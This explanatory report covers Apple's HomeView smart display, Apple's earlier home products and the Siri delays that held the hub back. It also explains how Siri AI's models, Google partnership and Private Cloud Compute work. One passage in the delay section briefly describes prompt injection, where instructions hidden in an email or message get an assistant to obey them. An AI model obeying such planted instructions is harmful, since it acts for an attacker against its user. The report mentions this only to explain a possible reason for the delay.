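# Apple's HomeView launch and its Siri AI home devices (October 2026)

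## Smart-home hubs and Apple's home products before 2024

On October 13, 2026, Apple announced HomeView, a 7-inch screen on a speaker base or wall mount that plays music, makes video calls and controls lights, locks and other connected home devices. It starts at $299 and went on sale on November 13 in the United States and several other countries, though not in the European Union. Apple launched it alongside the HomePod mini 2, a small speaker, and a new version of the Apple TV 4K streaming box. HomeView runs Siri AI, the rebuilt, more conversational version of Apple's Siri voice assistant that the company had announced in June.

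Apple had by then spent twelve years in the smart home, most of them well behind Amazon and Google.

### Speakers, displays and hubs

A smart speaker, such as Amazon's Echo or Apple's HomePod, is a loudspeaker with microphones, an internet connection and a voice assistant. People use it to play music, set timers, check the weather, ask quick questions and switch things on and off around the house. A smart display adds a screen, so it can also show photos, a calendar, doorbell camera video and video calls. Both kinds of device usually stay in one room and serve whoever is there, unlike a phone, which one person owns and carries.

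A home hub works in the background and needs neither a screen nor a loudspeaker. According to Apple's setup guide, a hub lets people control their accessories while away from home, share that control with others, and automate the accessories, such as turning on a porch light at sunset. The hub has to stay in the house, switched on and connected to the home Wi-Fi. A phone in another city usually cannot reach a lamp directly, so the hub receives the command and passes it on. If a home has several hubs, one is active and the others stand by to take over if it disconnects, according to The Ambient's *For Apple Home access you'll need an Apple TV, HomePod*.

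HomeView does all three jobs, so some headlines describe it as a hub and others as a smart display. Apple's product page uses "smart display".

### How a spoken command reaches a lamp

The HomePods Apple sold before Siri AI keep their microphones on to catch requests such as "Hey Siri, turn on the living-room lamp". Until someone says "Hey Siri", software inside the speaker checks the sound only for those words. In *HomePod arrives February 9, available to order this Friday* (2018), Apple promised that the speaker would send nothing to its servers until it detected them, and that it would then encrypt the audio and label it with an anonymous identifier instead of the owner's name.

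Apple's servers then interpret the words, which requires information about the particular home, such as that it has a "living room" with a "lamp" in it. According to *HomeKit communication security*, part of Apple's security documentation, the home software gives Siri a minimal, anonymous description of the home for this purpose, consisting of the names of its rooms, accessories and scenes. A scene is a group of settings that one command triggers, such as dimming the lights and lowering the blinds for a film.

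The command now has to get to the hub. A HomePod becomes a hub automatically when its owner sets it up, so in this example the microphone and the hub are in the same device. If the owner instead taps the lamp's button on an iPhone at the office, the phone sends the command over the internet to the hub at home. Apple's servers process the audio of a spoken request, but they can't read the phone's command because it is end-to-end encrypted.

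Finally, the hub contacts the lamp. The two devices verify each other's identity with cryptographic keys or certificates created when the owner installed the lamp, then open an encrypted session. The hub sends the instruction using either Apple's HomeKit Accessory Protocol or Matter, the industry's shared standard, and the lamp turns on.

A voice command can fail at any step, and the failures all look much the same to the user. The speaker can fail to detect the wake phrase, the assistant can misinterpret the request, the hub can lose its connection, or the lamp can be out of radio range.

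Apple also lets other manufacturers put Siri into their own devices, such as thermostats, but only with a HomePod nearby. The accessory detects "Hey Siri" itself and passes the audio to the HomePod, which checks for the phrase a second time and can cancel the request if it finds no match. The HomePod then communicates with Apple's servers and sends the spoken reply back to the accessory, which stores no user data.

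### Matter and Thread

For most of the smart home's history, a company that made light bulbs had to support Apple's, Amazon's and Google's systems separately, and a buyer had to check the box to see which ones a bulb worked with. Apple, Google, Samsung and other companies developed the Matter standard through a trade body, the Connectivity Standards Alliance, so that one accessory could work on every major platform. The project began in late 2019. ABI Research's *Long-Awaited Matter Smart Home Specification Arrives* reports that the target release date slipped from the end of 2020 to 2021 and then to autumn 2022, and that some in the industry doubted rivals would open their systems to one another. The alliance released Matter 1.0 in October 2022. Hertz (2022) listed lighting, heating and cooling controls and window coverings among the products it supported.

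Matter sets the format of the messages, and its first version can send them over Wi-Fi, Ethernet or Thread. It uses Bluetooth only during accessory setup, which in an Apple home starts with a PIN from the accessory's manufacturer. The owner's device verifies that the product is genuine and then issues it a certificate, a signed digital identity that the accessory presents every time it communicates with the home's Apple devices. A factory reset erases this identity, so the owner has to pair the accessory again.

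Matter is an open standard, but Apple requires users to set up a home hub before they can add a Matter accessory to its Home app, so an iPhone alone is not enough.

Thread is one of the networks that can carry Matter's messages. It uses low-power radio, which suits door sensors, locks and other devices that run for long periods on small batteries. It is also a mesh, meaning that messages can pass from one device to the next. The security company Intego gives the example of a smart plug, which draws power from the wall and so can relay traffic for nearby devices, extending the network's range.

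A Thread network connects to the home Wi-Fi and the internet through a border router, a device with both Thread and Wi-Fi radios. Before HomeView, Apple built this function into the HomePod mini, the second-generation HomePod and some models of the Apple TV 4K. Newer iPhones have a Thread radio and can pair with an accessory directly, but Apple's *If you see a 'Thread Border Router Required' or 'Needs Thread Network'* says that automations, notifications and remote control still need a border router in the house.

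### Apple's first decade in the home

Apple entered the market with software called HomeKit, which it announced on June 2, 2014 (Apple, 2014). HomeKit gave accessory makers a set of tools and a common protocol for connecting their products securely to the iPhone and Siri. In Apple's example, a person tells Siri they are "going to bed", and the lights dim, the doors lock, the garage closes and the thermostat adjusts. Apple released HomeKit to the public that September as part of iOS 8, the year's new iPhone software, and gave "Good morning" as the matching command (Apple, 2014).

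At first, HomeKit had almost no devices to control. Honeywell, Philips and Haier were among the early partners, but The Next Web's *Apple announces HomeKit, an SDK for controlling your home* (2014) noted that HomeKit did not work with most of the systems already on the market. IBTimes UK's *Apple HomeKit Launches With iOS 8* reported that the first compatible accessories were only about to reach shops a year after the announcement.

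HomeKit also lacked an app of its own for its first two years. In *Apple Is Making a Hail Mary Play to Save the Smart Home*, Pullen (2016) wrote that a person with two brands of HomeKit bulb in one living room needed two apps to turn them on by touch, and that some of the apps were dreadful. On June 13, 2016, Apple announced a single Home app in which people could control every accessory and combine them into scenes (Apple, 2016). The company counted nearly 100 products adopting HomeKit that year. The whole platform has since come to be called Apple Home.

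The hub in those years was usually an Apple TV, then sold from $149, though an iPad left at home also worked. According to a 9to5Mac setup guide, the third-generation Apple TV could relay commands from outside the house, but automations needed the fourth generation or later. The Apple TV was an inexpensive hub for a family that already wanted one for films, but it did not provide an always-on microphone. Apple relied on the iPhone for that. Pullen's iPhone sometimes failed to respond to "Hey Siri", while the seven microphones of an Amazon Echo picked up commands over loud rock music. This was one writer's experience at home, but the hardware did differ, and Apple soon had a speaker of its own in development.

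Apple unveiled the HomePod in June 2017 and promised it for December but missed that date, according to MacStories' *Apple Announces HomePod Available to Order This Friday*. The speaker went on sale in the United States, Britain and Australia on February 9, 2018, for $349. Apple marketed it mainly as a music player, with seven tweeters, a large woofer and software that adjusted the sound to the room. It was also a home hub that could control hundreds of accessories at launch. Sales were disappointing, and AppleInsider's *Apple releases $99 HomePod mini smart speaker* later cited reports that Apple was considering a cheaper model to lift "lackluster sales and market share".

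Apple announced a cheaper model, the $99 HomePod mini, on October 13, 2020, and it reached customers in the week of November 16 (Apple, 2020). It was 3.3 inches tall, could tell family members apart by voice, and came with Intercom, a feature that plays a spoken message on speakers in other rooms. It also contained a Thread radio, which the launch announcement did not mention. The $349 full-size HomePod gained one only with its second generation in 2023, so the mini was the better hub for more than two years.

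Apple rebuilt the software behind Apple Home at about the same time. It introduced the new "architecture" in late 2022, withdrew it after problems, and released it again in March 2023. Support for the old version ended on February 10, 2026, and the Home app then stopped working for some people who had not upgraded, according to MacRumors' *Apple Home*, an archive of news on the platform. The new architecture does not support iPads as hubs, according to Apple's *Access Home accessories while away from your Mac*, so households that had relied on one had to buy a HomePod or an Apple TV to keep controlling their homes remotely after upgrading. At the end of 2023, Apple sold two smart speakers and a TV box that could serve as home hubs, but no smart display.

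### The lead of Amazon and Google

Amazon introduced its assistant, Alexa, in 2014, the same year as HomeKit. Fried (2026) recalls in *Apple bets AI can finally make us want a smart home* that Alexa "shocked the tech world" and made an automated home seem close. Google announced its own speaker, Google Home, in 2016, and later also sold home devices under the Nest name. Amazon had been selling speakers for more than three years by the time Reisinger (2018), in *Apple HomePod Launches With Big Sound*, described the HomePod as Apple's answer to both companies.

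Amazon had also cut the Echo's price from $179 in June 2016 to $100 by January 2018, when Fortune (2018) compared it with the HomePod and called Apple's speaker expensive. The HomePod cost $349, more than three times as much, so the Echo was the easy choice for a family that wanted voice control in several rooms. Apple did not match Amazon's 2018 price until it released the HomePod mini in late 2020.

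The effect was still visible when HomeView appeared. *Apple challenges Amazon's Echo and Ring with its new smart home lineup* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Apple had 7% of US smart speaker owners in October 2026 and Amazon had about two-thirds. These figures include speakers bought years earlier as well as recent purchases, and they leave out people who run an Apple home from just a phone and an Apple TV. These limitations probably don't explain the whole gap, which is more than nine to one.

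The market that Amazon leads has been shrinking. US spending on smart speakers fell 9% in 2024 and another 7% in 2025, according to figures Fried obtained from the research firm Circana. Smart displays also did poorly before partly recovering in 2026. Paul Gagnon of Circana told Fried that the smart home had been stuck in an "early adopters phase" for quite a while. Amazon and Google have since given their devices newer AI assistants, and both sell smart displays for less than HomeView.

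### Two weaknesses in Apple's position

Apple had worked on the smart home for a decade "without major success", according to *Apple brings AI-powered Siri home with US$299 HomeView hub* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times. Analysts said the two main hurdles were the difficulty of getting Apple's devices to work with a wide range of other companies' gadgets and Siri's limited ability to give useful answers.

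Apple was partly responsible for the shortage of gadgets. In HomeKit's early years, it required manufacturers to build an authentication chip into every accessory. Pullen granted that this made the products more secure, but the chips were subject to delays, and compatible devices were slow to reach the shops. Amazon had no such requirement, so almost any new gadget could support Alexa. Apple dropped the requirement in 2018 with iOS 11.3, which let accessories prove their identity without the chip. Matter then removed much of the remaining reason to build for Amazon and Google first. The shortage was much smaller in 2026 than in 2016, but analysts still raised it, which suggests that Matter had not fully solved it.

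Siri's answers were the harder problem, particularly on a speaker, which has no screen. In 2020, the HomePod mini could send web search results to the user's iPhone. This was convenient, but a person who had asked the speaker a question ended up looking at a phone. Matter could not fix this, since it only carries a command after an assistant has interpreted it. Apple had to rebuild Siri, and delays in that work held HomeView back until late 2026.

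## How the delayed Siri held back the hub, 2024 to spring 2026

Apple had a HomeView ready for regulatory testing in October 2024, two years before it announced the product. It had already shown the public a new version of Siri, which it expected to finish within months.

### The Siri of June 2024

Apple introduced Apple Intelligence at its annual developer conference, WWDC, on June 10, 2024. The set of AI models and features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac included a more personal Siri.

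Apple (2024) said that if a user asked "When is Mom's flight landing?", for example, Siri would find the flight details and check them against live tracking data. It could play a podcast that a friend had recommended, even if the user had forgotten whether the recommendation came by text or email. Apple calls this kind of information personal context. Siri would also gain onscreen awareness, the ability to use whatever is on the display. A user who received a friend's new address in a message could tell Siri to add it to the friend's contact card. Siri would be able to take hundreds of new actions in and across apps.

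These requests are much harder than turning on a lamp. To answer the flight question, Siri has to work out who "Mom" is, find the right flight in the user's messages and emails, and look up its status. Apple planned to handle the search with a "semantic index", a store of the user's messages, email, files and contacts that software can search by meaning. It relied on App Intents, a framework through which apps make their functions available to Siri, for the actions. A large language model would interpret the request and coordinate the search and actions. Errors compound across steps, so if each of three steps works 90% of the time, the whole request works only 73% of the time.

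Apple announced the new Siri without giving a release date. It promised a first test version of Apple Intelligence that autumn, with some features to follow over the next year. In *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*, Ulanoff (2025) reports that Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, later said the company had expected to deliver the Siri features by December 2024 or, failing that, by spring 2025.

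Apple then used the unfinished features to promote the iPhone 16 at its launch in September 2024. In one commercial, the actor Bella Ramsey asked Siri for the name of a man Ramsey had met with at a café a couple of months earlier.

### The hub in October 2024

HomeView underwent regulatory testing in October 2024, according to a document from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that approves devices with radio transmitters. Aaron Perris, a MacRumors contributor, found the document just after the 2026 launch event. MacRumors' *Apple's Long-Delayed HomeView Was Already Being Tested in 2024* (2026) reports that the device was running what would now be HomeView software 18. That number matches iOS 18, the iPhone software of autumn 2024.

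In *Der Apple HomeView war schon 2024 „fertig“*, the German journalist Schwuchow (2026) concluded from the same document that the product had been finished since 2024. He also cited its processor, the A18, which Apple put in that year's iPhones. He wrote that during the wait Apple gave the new Apple TV a more recent chip than first planned, but didn't change HomeView's.

The document and the chip are good evidence that the hardware design dates from 2024, but they don't show that the device was "finished". A device can go through radio testing while its software is still full of faults and before a factory can build it in large numbers.

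Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Apple meant to sell the hub soon afterwards. Apple wanted to present it at an event in March 2025, together with a new home operating system, according to a Bloomberg report cited in BGR's *Apple Keeps Teasing homeOS*. That would have been about five months after the FCC testing and within the period when Federighi expected the new Siri.

### The postponement of March 2025

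On March 7, 2025, Apple delayed the features. "It's going to take us longer than we thought to deliver on these features," its spokeswoman Jacqueline Roy told the blogger John Gruber, in a statement reprinted in TidBITS's *Apple Delays “More Personalized” Siri* (2025). Apple expected to release them "in the coming year", which could have meant 2025 or 2026, and confirmed in June that it meant 2026.

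Roy also listed what Apple had added to Siri in the previous six months: typed requests, answers about how to use Apple's products, and a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT. None of these features gave Siri access to personal context.

A week later, Bloomberg reported that Walker, the executive in charge of Siri, had told staff at an internal meeting that the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Willison (2025) quotes the passage in *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*. The figures come from a leak rather than a published test, and it is unclear which requests Apple counted. But even at 80%, the assistant would fail one request in five, which makes it a poor fit for a kitchen device that a whole family uses.

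Apple explained the delay publicly in June, at the next WWDC. Federighi said on stage that the work "needed more time to reach our high-quality bar", as Fortune (2025) reported, and he gave more detail in interviews. Apple had planned two versions of the new Siri architecture. The first, V1, was working at the time of the 2024 conference, and Apple spent months extending it to more apps and improving its search. It never became reliable enough, so in spring 2025 Apple decided to move to V2, a more uniform design covering all of Siri. Federighi told Ulanoff that Apple was not starting over, since V1 made up roughly half of V2. V2 was already running inside Apple by June, but not well enough for him to announce a date.

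Federighi told the Wall Street Journal that V1 could handle basic requests but broke down when people went "off the beaten path", and people can ask Siri anything about whatever is on their phones. Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, added that the error rate was unacceptable (Stern, 2025, *Apple Execs on What Went Wrong With Siri, iOS 26 and More*). This agrees with the leaked figures.

Gruber (2025) gave a less flattering account in *Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino*, arguing that Apple had promoted vaporware, a product that exists only in its maker's announcements. He had attended the press briefings at the 2024 conference, where Apple's staff demonstrated writing tools, photo editing and other features live, but not the personal Siri. They did not demonstrate it at the iPhone launch in September either. He called the film shown at the conference a "concept video".

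Federighi denied this to Stern and said that Apple had filmed "real working software". He and Gruber could both be right, because Apple needed only one good take for the film, while a live demonstration has to work for every group of journalists. Even at the 80% success rate of March 2025, five demonstrations in a row would all have worked only about a third of the time. Gruber's observation suggests that Apple knew the software was fragile when it began advertising it, but doesn't prove that the software was fake.

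In *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*, the programmer Willison (2025) offered another theory, which he called a hunch. He suspected that Apple was worried about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or message and the assistant obeys them. An assistant that reads private messages and can act in apps is an obvious target. Apple's own explanations were about reliability.

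### Management changes and lawsuits

In March 2025, Apple moved responsibility for Siri from its AI chief, John Giannandrea, to another executive, Mike Rockwell (Tsai, 2026, *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*). On December 1, 2025, Apple (2025) announced that Giannandrea was stepping down and would retire the following spring. Amar Subramanya joined from Microsoft to lead Apple's AI models and research, reporting to Federighi. He had earlier spent 16 years at Google, where he ran engineering for its Gemini assistant. Apple thanked Giannandrea and did not blame him for the delay, but Bloomberg's *Apple AI Head John Giannandrea to Leave After Chaotic Stint* (2025) described a "fumbled entry into generative AI".

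Apple customer Peter Landsheft filed the first proposed class action in California in March 2025, over iPhones that Apple had advertised with Siri features that did not exist. The next month the National Advertising Division, a US advertising watchdog whose decisions are not binding, objected to an "Available Now" banner that Apple had placed above descriptions of several features, including the new Siri. Apple withdrew a related video, according to Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026).

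A survey by the customers' lawyers suggested that the Siri advertising had added 5.5% to what people would pay for a phone. Over about 37 million phones at an average of roughly $1,110, that came to $2.26 billion. In May 2026, Apple agreed to settle for $250 million, about 11% of that sum, without admitting wrongdoing. Owners can claim $25 a phone, or up to $95 if few people apply, according to Berg's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI* (2026). Claims are open until December 21, 2026, according to AppleInsider's *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features* (2026). Apple had argued that it told customers from the start that features would arrive over time, and that it had already delivered nearly two dozen of them, but no court ruled on this defence.

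In a separate case that the settlement does not cover, shareholders led by South Korea's National Pension Service allege that Apple misled investors about Siri's progress, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026). Apple asked the judge to dismiss the claims in February 2026. It argued that there was no proof it knew in June 2024 that the features would take longer than expected, Channel Africa's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction* reported.

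The hub's timetable gives Apple's argument some support, although neither case is about the hub. If Apple had privately expected Siri to be two years late, it would have had little reason to put a device that depended on Siri through FCC testing in October 2024. But the hardware team may have believed what the Siri team told them.

### The forecasts

For nearly two years before Apple announced the hub in October 2026, the public knew about it only through leaks, mostly from Bloomberg. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that the device had been finished since 2024 and had missed its March 2025 launch because Siri wasn't ready. It described a 7-inch display in two versions, one for the wall and one on a speaker base, priced at around $350 (MacRumors' *Apple's 2026 Home Hub Could Cost $350*).

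The new launch window was March to April 2026, alongside iOS 26.4, the iPhone update that was supposed to include the new Siri (MacRumors' *Apple's 2026 Smart Home Revamp*). By then, Federighi had told employees that the rebuilt assistant would be a "much bigger upgrade" than the one Apple had first announced. Apple had also turned to Google for a custom Gemini model to power part of the new Siri.

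Siri was then delayed again. PYMNTS's *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Claims It Misled Investors* cites a February 11, 2026 report that some of the features due in March would probably wait until May, and others until September. Apple released no hub that spring, and introduced the new assistant, now called Siri AI, on June 8 (Apple, 2026). In July, Bloomberg forecast that the hub would follow between October and early 2027 (MacRumors' *All-New Apple Home Hub Reportedly Launching as Soon as October*).

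| Period | Expected date for the new Siri | Expected date for the hub | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | December 2024 to spring 2025 | March 2025 | Apple missed both |
| Late 2025 | March to April 2026 | March to April 2026 | Apple missed both |
| July 2026 | September 2026, after the June announcement | October 2026 to early 2027 | HomeView went on sale on November 13, 2026 |

The leaks were more accurate about the hardware than the dates. They correctly described the screen size and the two versions. The leaked price of $350 was about $50 too high, and MacRumors' *Apple's 2026 Smart Home Lineup* still repeated it in July 2026. Bloomberg had reported in 2025 that Apple's operations staff were looking for ways to cut the cost, so the figure may have been accurate when sources gave it.

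Reports before the launch got the names wrong. In summer 2025, Christoffel suggested in *Apple’s ‘HomeKit’ brand could disappear in big new smart home push* that Apple might call the device HomePod Touch, and several outlets expected its operating system to be called "homeOS". MacRumors found the name HomeView only a week before the launch, in a trademark filing by a shell company. Apple calls the operating system HomeView software.

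### Did Siri cause the delay?

Apple has said publicly that the personal Siri was late because of poor reliability. The FCC document shows that the hub existed in October 2024. The claim that Apple held back a finished hub because of Siri comes from unnamed sources. Several outlets repeated it, but MacRumors and BGR both credit Bloomberg, so their reports don't independently confirm it.

The timing supports Bloomberg's account that Siri's delays held back the hub. The hub's expected date moved each time Siri's did, and Apple announced the device four months after it introduced Siri AI. The new Apple TV and HomePod mini seem to have waited too. Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that Apple had finished them months earlier, according to The Next Web's *Apple’s new smart home hardware has been finished for months*.

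The first HomeViews shipped with software version 26.5, which was about six months old, and buyers had to install an update during setup (MacRumors' *Apple Releases Updated HomeView Software 27.2 Before Launch* (2026)). This is weaker evidence, but it suggests that Apple had factory software ready by about May 2026, before it announced Siri AI. Manufacturers often load software well before a product goes on sale, so some of the six-month gap may be normal.

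Apple was also trying to lower the price, and it planned to have the Chinese company BYD assemble the hub in Vietnam, although Apple normally starts making a new kind of product in China. Either could have contributed to the delay, but Siri is the only cause given in the reports.

Apple could have launched the hub with the old Siri, which it had sold on HomePods since 2018. That assistant could have worked on a screen that played music, made video calls and controlled the lights. But according to Bloomberg's sources, Apple thought that launching without the new Siri "would degrade the user experience". The delay to Siri is therefore very probably the main reason Apple missed March 2025. It is also the most likely reason for the second miss, in spring 2026, though the evidence there is mostly that the two schedules slipped together.

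## How the rebuilt Siri AI works (June to September 2026)

Apple announced Siri AI at its developer conference on June 8, 2026, and released it with iOS 27 on September 14. In *iOS 27 Review*, Moren (2026) called it the major feature of an update otherwise devoted largely to small fixes. Siri AI can draw on a user's personal information, recognize what is on the screen and take actions in apps, abilities Apple had promised two years earlier. It can also search the web and answer follow-up questions, and a new Siri app saves past conversations and syncs them across a user's devices.

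### From a spoken question to an answer

If someone asks an iPhone for the confirmation number of a hotel they booked months ago, which is one of Apple's examples, the phone first has to turn the speech into text. Apple's most powerful devices have a new AI model for dictation. In a comparison run by Apple, people preferred its transcripts 44.7% of the time and the old system's 17.6%, and presumably had no preference in the remaining cases. These results are for dictating text, so they don't show how often Siri AI mishears a question. *The New Siri AI*, a blog post written during the summer test period, found that Apple's dictation still felt "a bit behind", though the assistant understood most requests.

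A language model then interprets the text and has to recognise that the answer is in the user's email, not on the web. Software that Apple calls the system orchestrator connects the model to the Spotlight index, a searchable catalogue of the emails, messages, photos and files on the device. Apple rebuilt this index to be more comprehensive for Siri AI, according to MacRumors' *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI* (2026). A search of the index finds the hotel's email, and the model extracts the number.

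If the index misses the email, even a very good language model cannot give the right answer. The index covers other companies' apps only if their developers connect them to Spotlight. HomeView gets personal context from an iPhone, so it depends on the same index.

In July, Federico Viticci, who reviews Apple's software every year, gave an example of onscreen awareness in MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*. He had a route from Gaeta to Rome open in Apple Maps and told Siri AI, in a mix of Italian and English, that he didn't like "this route" because it crossed too many mountains. Siri AI suggested joining the motorway at Cassino and built a new route, which he found perfect.

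The orchestrator uses a second on-device component, the App Toolbox, to take actions. Apple's examples include drafting an email and editing and sharing a set of photos. One request can combine several of these abilities. A user who receives a text about a potluck dinner can discuss with Siri AI what to bring, then have it save a recipe in the Notes app. Developers have to update their apps with new features of App Intents, the framework Apple had planned to use for the 2024 version of Siri. Viticci tried an early update of the writing app Drafts, and Siri AI created a note in it within seconds.

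Finally, Siri AI can read the answer aloud. The newest devices generate a more expressive voice, which Apple's listeners rated 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for the existing voice. Apple considers a difference of 0.1 highly noticeable. The gap was wider for casual language, such as text messages, where the new voice scored 4.24 and the existing one 3.82.

### The five models

Apple uses a family of five models for Siri AI and its other AI features. It measures the size of the on-device models in parameters, the numbers a model learns during training.

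| Model | Where it runs | Size and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | 3 billion parameters; the basic on-device model |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's most powerful devices | 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time; dictation and expressive voices |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple chips | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple chips | Creating and editing images |
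| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Servers with NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud | Complex reasoning and tasks that use several tools |

AFM 3 Core Advanced is unusually large for a model that runs on a phone. A language model normally has to fit in working memory, which is fast but limited. Apple instead keeps the full model in flash storage, alongside photos and apps, and loads only the parts needed for each request.

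Many large models activate only some of their parts, called experts, but select new ones for every token (a word or piece of a word). Flash storage is too slow to load new experts that often. Apple's model selects a set of experts when it processes the request and changes them only periodically while it generates the answer. Other experts always stay in memory, which further reduces the data the phone has to move.

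Apple tested the new models mainly against its own from 2025. For text, human graders preferred AFM 3 Core on 45.6% of prompts and its predecessor on 23.3%. The server model improved much more, with graders preferring AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7% of prompts and its predecessor on 8.7%. AFM 3 Cloud Pro raised overall satisfaction by about another 10%. These figures show large gains in a year but don't compare Apple's models with those of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

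### What Google contributes

Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration on January 12, 2026. The next Apple models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology", according to the joint statement published by Google (2026).

The companies did not disclose the terms. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites a Bloomberg report that Apple would pay $1 billion a year and a Financial Times report that the deal was a cloud-computing contract, not a licence. It also says Apple would have access to a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, 60 times as many as Apple's largest on-device model.

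In June, Amar Subramanya, Apple's head of AI models, described how the company had trained the four models that run on Apple chips. Apple used its own data and then refined the models "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). In this technique, called distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. The resulting model can have much of the stronger model's ability and still be small enough to run on a phone.

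Subramanya's description left out AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the most capable of the five models. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that Apple distilled all five from unspecified Gemini models. Apple has not disclosed the size of AFM 3 Cloud Pro, so it is unclear whether the reported 1.2-trillion-parameter model is closely related to it or only supplied training material.

Google also provides computing power. Apple trained the models on TPUs, Google's AI chips, and runs AFM 3 Cloud Pro in Google's data centres. NVIDIA says the servers there use its Blackwell chips. Siri AI therefore depends on Google for the quality of its models and for the servers that handle its hardest requests.

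### On the device or on a server

Apple runs simpler tasks on the device and sends those that need a larger model to Private Cloud Compute, its system of servers for AI requests. The Spotlight index always stays on the device. But a server model needs the relevant text to answer a question about an email, so some personal information has to leave the device.

Users have little control over whether a request runs on the device or on a server. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) examined the version of Apple Intelligence that preceded Siri AI. The device chose between its own model and the server without telling the user, and had no setting to keep everything local. The choice was also hard to guess, since proofreading and rewriting text ran on the device while summarising it ran on a server.

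Siri AI doesn't show the choice either. MacStories called its interface a "black box" that doesn't show when the model is reasoning for longer. In the July test version, error messages seemed more common on requests that took a long time, which Viticci thought might point to problems with the larger server model.

### Private Cloud Compute

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that its servers keep no user data after they answer a request, Apple staff can't look inside the servers while they run, and outside researchers can check both claims. With most cloud services, users have to rely on the company's promise about what it does with their data.

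Dittmar and colleagues describe how a request travels. The phone first proves to an Apple identity service that it is entitled to use the system, and receives a digital pass. Apple signs the pass with a "blind signature", which is a little like signing a sealed envelope. Apple can later confirm that the signature is its own, but can't tell whose pass it was. The phone trades the pass for a batch of tokens, each meant to be used for one request.

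The phone checks that the server is running approved software, then encrypts the request and sends it with a token through a relay that another company operates. The relay receives the phone's internet address but can't decrypt the request. It passes the request without the address to Apple's server, which decrypts it. The address and the contents of the request stay separate only as long as Apple and the relay company don't share their data.

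The server must decrypt a question to answer it, and an email from a hotel will usually contain the guest's name. The user's privacy then depends on the server deleting the request, which encryption cannot guarantee. The server's software has to delete it, so outside inspection of that software is important.

Apple publishes the finished programs that run on its servers, and researchers can run them themselves. A user's device keeps a log of the server software it has interacted with. Apple offers rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws, according to Neowin's *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers* (2026).

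The inspection is limited because Apple publishes only part of the source code, the human-readable form of the software, and researchers can't rebuild the finished programs from it to check that the two match. Dittmar and colleagues had to work backwards from the programs on Apple's devices. They confirmed that the devices used the published protocol and that the answers did not depend on earlier requests. This is consistent with the servers deleting everything, but a server could store requests without using them in later answers.

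The team also found that Apple's servers checked the passes and tokens less strictly than its documentation described. One design detail could let someone with the right server access tell which requests came from the same device. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but did not change the system. The researchers still concluded that Apple had shown trustworthy AI for sensitive data to be feasible on phones.

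Their tests ended in March 2026, before Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises the same protections there. Apple controls the software, and its devices will only use server software that it has approved. Security features in the Google servers' Intel, NVIDIA and Google chips isolate data during processing. For the most sensitive components, security systems from at least two independent manufacturers must verify the software. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every piece of Google hardware in the system, which makes it harder to add a tampered machine unnoticed. Google Cloud says it and Apple built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it.

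These protections were not all in place in June. Apple planned to add them gradually over the summer test period, and to publish more technical detail and open its research programme for the Google servers later in the year. An audit report published by Apple (2026) does not cover the expansion, because Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over how it sets up Private Cloud Compute only for the year to April 30, 2026. The published evidence is therefore much stronger for the original system than for the part that runs Apple's most capable model.

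### Devices, languages and limits

Siri AI runs on the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, all iPhone 16 and later models, iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or newer, the iPad mini with an A17 Pro chip, and the Vision Pro headset. Recent Apple Watches can use it when a compatible iPhone is nearby. The list Apple published in June included no HomePod or Apple TV.

The expressive voices and improved dictation need newer hardware: an iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro or 17 Pro Max, or a recent iPad or Mac with at least 12 GB of memory. The Vision Pro with an M5 chip also gets the voices, but Apple does not mention the dictation for it. The iPhone 16, released in the same year as HomeView's A18 processor, is not on this shorter list.

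Siri AI was available only in English at first. Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* reported that Apple promised those languages for October, and Apple announced additional languages on October 26. People in the European Union can use Siri AI on a Mac, Apple Watch or Vision Pro, but not on an iPhone or iPad. Apple blames this restriction on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Siri AI is not available at all in China, where Apple is still dealing with regulatory requirements.

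The assistant is free, but Apple limits the use of features that need its larger server models. According to a support document quoted by MacStories, subscribers to most plans for iCloud+, Apple's paid online storage, will get higher limits starting with the 27.3 software release.

Apple also announced AI features for its Home app in June. People can search their security camera recordings, read summaries of them, and create an automation by describing it. The camera features require iCloud+ and a compatible camera, according to Thurrott's *Apple Reveals New Siri AI and Other Software Updates* (2026).

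### How it performed on phones

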